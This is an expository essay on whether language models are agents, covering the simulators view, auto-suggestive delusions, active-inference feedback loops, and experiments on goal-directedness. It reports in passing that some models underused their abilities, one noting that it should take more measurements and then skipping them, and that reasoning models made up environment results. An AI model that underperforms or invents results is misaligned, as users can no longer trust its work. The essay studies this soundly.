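*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a model trained on text to a law of physics. The same law governs a woman running for a bus and a rock rolling downhill, but the law doesn't have the woman's goal of catching the bus. Similarly, a model can continue a story with a smuggler's plans or with those of the guard who catches him. The essay calls the model a simulator and proposes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

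According to the essay, the model itself isn't an agent, because its developers didn't train it to achieve any particular task and it would simulate agents with opposite goals equally readily. Predictive training also gives it no direct incentive to control its prompts because, as Byrnes pointed out, a guess can't change text that somebody has already written. Its predictions don't consistently advance the goals of the characters it portrays, since the most probable next event in a story may ruin the villain's plan. The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared the early model GPT-3 to a chameleon, or to an engine that could drive many agents.

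Portraying an agent can still have the same effects as being one. A model that plays a purchasing clerk and has access to a company's account actually buys things, unlike an actor who plays a burglar and steals nothing. Conjecture accepts this and warns against dismissing capable artificial agents just because the network behind them was built to predict words.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists the simulator as only one of several things a language model might be. Others include a loose collection of heuristics and an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy. Such an agent might accept a worse forecast now to make later text easier to predict, much as the programs in Krueger's experiment came to guess high. Low error on existing text can't rule out such an agent, because it and a simulator would do equally well on that text by predicting honestly. The argument about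 incentives also applies only to predictive training. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, and training favours outputs that lead to success.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can predict an expert accurately and still perform badly in the expert's place. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader with private information about whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not on the private information, correctly learns that a profit follows every trade. If the model then trades by doing whatever it predicts the trader would do, it buys half the time and sells half the time. It predicts a profit after each trade but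 makes one only half the time.

Unlike the trader's purchase, the model's own purchase is not evidence that the stock will rise. Treating it as evidence is like moving a barometer's needle by hand and then expecting rain. Douglas and colleagues call this mistake an auto-suggestive delusion, a term from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others. A language model can make the same mistake when it guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a paper. The guess becomes part of the text it is continuing, and because people who name an author usually know the name, the model goes on as though Maxwell's authorship were established.

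A related mistake concerns what the model will do later. In a game with three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and someone then asks it for the moves of a player who wins. Among the random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. The chance that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

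(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

So the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then predict only winning moves. Instead, it chooses its first move as if a less competent player would make the rest. Beni and Friston's traveller, who assumed she would reach the station and inferred that she would take the bus, could make the same mistake on a journey with several changes.

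Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. It starts with a diamond in half its games after one round of training, two-thirds after two and four-fifths after three. Its chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to the best possible policy in any game that ends in a win or a loss and has a finite number of rounds, situations and moves. The model must initially give every move some chance. Training the trading model on its own trades would also correct its delusion, since its purchases don't reliably come before a rise.

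The researchers tested both repairs on small models. In one experiment, a model had to set 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten of the correct positions never changed. The other five were random in each game, but the players in the training data knew them. The model learned the ten and wrongly predicted that its first guess at the other five would work. Training on its own attempts reduced the gap between its predictions and what happened from 1.39 to 0.18, measured by the same kind of divergence that appears in the free-energy formula. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because no training could reveal the random positions. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of training on its own games raised a model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win.

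These experiments don't show how much such errors matter in large language models. But neither error comes from bad prediction, so training on more records of the same kind wouldn't remove them. Removing them requires a loop that changes the model's parameters, although a tool can help within a single run by supplying the missing fact, as when looking up the paper shows that Maxwell didn't write it.

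### Was a loop all that was missing?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argued that language models already fitted the theory of active inference in most respects. Training reduces a model's prediction error, as perception does in that theory. A model's outputs also affect the world, because people post them online, follow the plans in them and pick up ideas from them. But the models lacked a tight feedback loop, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and few of the old model's effects reached the new one.

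Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop by training models on their published outputs, then on their conversations, and eventually continuously. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and learn to make the world match their predictions. A model's output could move the world towards its predictions. Suppose 60 per cent of people write "adviser" and 40 per cent write "advisor", and a model that always uses the more common spelling produces half of all new text. Then 80 per cent of new uses of the word will be spelled "adviser", and the spelling will be easier for the next model to predict.

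Nothing in this case has chosen "adviser" for its effect. Kulveit's essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a process closer to steering. A model produces a good explanation of a formula, people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers, and the next round of training strengthens whatever in the model produced it. The explanation then persists partly because of its effects, as Larry Wright's criterion requires, but so did the leak that kept the scientist unconscious. The process would look more like the pursuit of a goal if many explanations competed and training kept those that spread. Kulveit's essay says that none of this means the model will "want" anything.

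Since 2023, developers have built systems that feed the results of a model's actions back to it within a single run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers moved from wording prompts well to choosing what information a model receives, and then to building harnesses that let it act, see the result and recover from errors. In the most recent stage, developers also use interactive tasks to train the model itself to plan and use tools. Some systems use records of earlier runs to update the model, the harness or both.

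This differs slightly from the loop that Kulveit and colleagues had in mind. They counted web search and training with rewards as only a minimal version of that loop, because a model's actions after release still didn't affect its later training. The newer training also doesn't test their prediction, because it rewards finished tasks. If the resulting models act like agents, that isn't evidence that a system that only reduces prediction error would come to act like one.

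### A key that opens nothing

In Arghal's grid experiment, a model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, which gives some evidence of how prediction and goal pursuit mix in one system. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of the whole grid and moved one square at a time towards a target. Arghal and colleagues used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with ten runs on each.

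The model chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but chose the best move only 67 per cent of the time on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. This supports describing the model as seeking the target, because a fixed habit such as drifting to the right would have helped on some grids and hurt on their mirror images.

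When the key was useless, three-quarters of the model's wrong moves went towards it. In another test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, and it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71 per cent of runs with the key present and 76 per cent without it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That fits the simulators view, because someone predicting a typical player's moves would expect the player to take the key. Despite this tendency, the model still mostly followed the goal in the prompt.

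The researchers also trained small programs to predict the model's moves from its internal activity. The best program identified the next move 42 per cent of the time just before the model began to reason in text and 66 per cent of the time after the reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the activity carried some information about moves well ahead. The program's accuracy in reconstructing the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it, perhaps because the model needed less of the map once it had chosen a move.

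Feedback mattered little in this experiment. The model could see the whole grid and every legal move worked, so a planner that saw the grid only at the start could have done just as well.

### Able but not trying

Getting lost in a maze may show that a model plans badly, not that it doesn't have the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully models used the abilities they had. Their formula is

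goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 16.2 centimetres but actually averages 15.9, it gains 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.2, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures less well and also averages 15.9 scores 1 if that is the most its skill allows.

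To estimate each model's skill, the researchers asked it only to find the height of one block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

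Another task tested whether models could correct for disturbances. A model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while one action in five was replaced by a random one and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared among the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1. Neither did the task perfectly, but both coped with disturbances about as well as they did when their only task was to build a specified pair of towers.

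These models are now old, and the scores cover only the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been following a preference for short answers that it acquired in training. A high score doesn't prove agency either, since a thermostat always does the one thing it can do and would presumably score 1 by this formula.

Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's responses. A predictor might well do this, since the result of a measurement is more text to predict. To close the loop, the harness has to stop the model after each command and insert the real result. Otherwise, the model would be responding to results it made up.

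### Definitions with and without norms

A model in a working harness is an agent by the definitions that engineers now use. Guo and colleagues count any system that perceives, keeps track of its situation, decides, acts and adapts to feedback to carry out a task, and exclude single answers and fixed scripts. The task can come from anywhere, because they treat the goal as a condition of a particular run and not as part of the agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses the term autonomy in means for independence in how a system does its task, as opposed to autonomy in ends. Its definition excludes the thermostat, which has no model of what its actions do and can't adapt if their effects change.

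Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, objects that researchers use "agent" for both a chain of language models giving medical advice and simulated robots playing hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a lasting effect on the environment, the pursuit of goals through plans with several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. A robot vacuum cleaner meets these requirements, but a simple chatbot doesn't. Language models with tools are borderline, and qualify if their behaviour shows goals "beyond simple pattern matching". This last condition is hard to apply, because the model that repaired a program may have done so by matching patterns from thousands of earlier repairs, and it's unclear why that would stop the repair from being its goal.

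Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject the engineers' approach. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 and conclude that language models don't meet them. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, so it lacks individuality. It has no norms of its own, because developers choose the loss function and nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. It mostly reacts to prompts, so it isn't the source of its activity in the way a swimming bacterium is. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", whose output has the structure of purposeful human writing without a purpose behind it.

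Tools weaken only one part of this argument. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and acts on notes he has left himself. They accept that a model which writes its own plans and reads them back is partly the source of what it does next, but they say that a model never recognises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This no longer holds when a model runs tests on its own code, because a failed test can lead it to try again without anyone prompting it, though someone else still decided that the tests should pass.

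Reinforcement learning doesn't change that. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes goal-setting among the abilities that newer training aims to develop. A model might set itself the goal of reading the log first, but that goal serves the repair, and the developers decide what counts as a successful repair. For Barandiaran and Almendros, then, no improvement in skill or feedback could make such a system an agent. Their objection is less convincing to anyone who thinks the courier pursues her employer's goals as her own, though she also has needs that the model lacks.

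### One network, two negotiators

Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that it is hard to say which thing would be the agent. Suppose two companies use the same network to negotiate a sale. One company's harness prompts it to get a high price, and the other's prompts it to get a low one. Each run makes offers, reads the replies and changes its tactics, so by Guo's definition there are two agents with opposed goals. But both runs use the same parameters, and the network contains neither goal until a prompt supplies it.

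The simulators view handles this case well, since one simulator can portray both negotiators. But some tendencies don't come from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues found that their models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, and that this order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. So although the price a negotiator seeks is specific to the run, its readiness to give up early may come from the network, and would then affect both the buyer and the seller.
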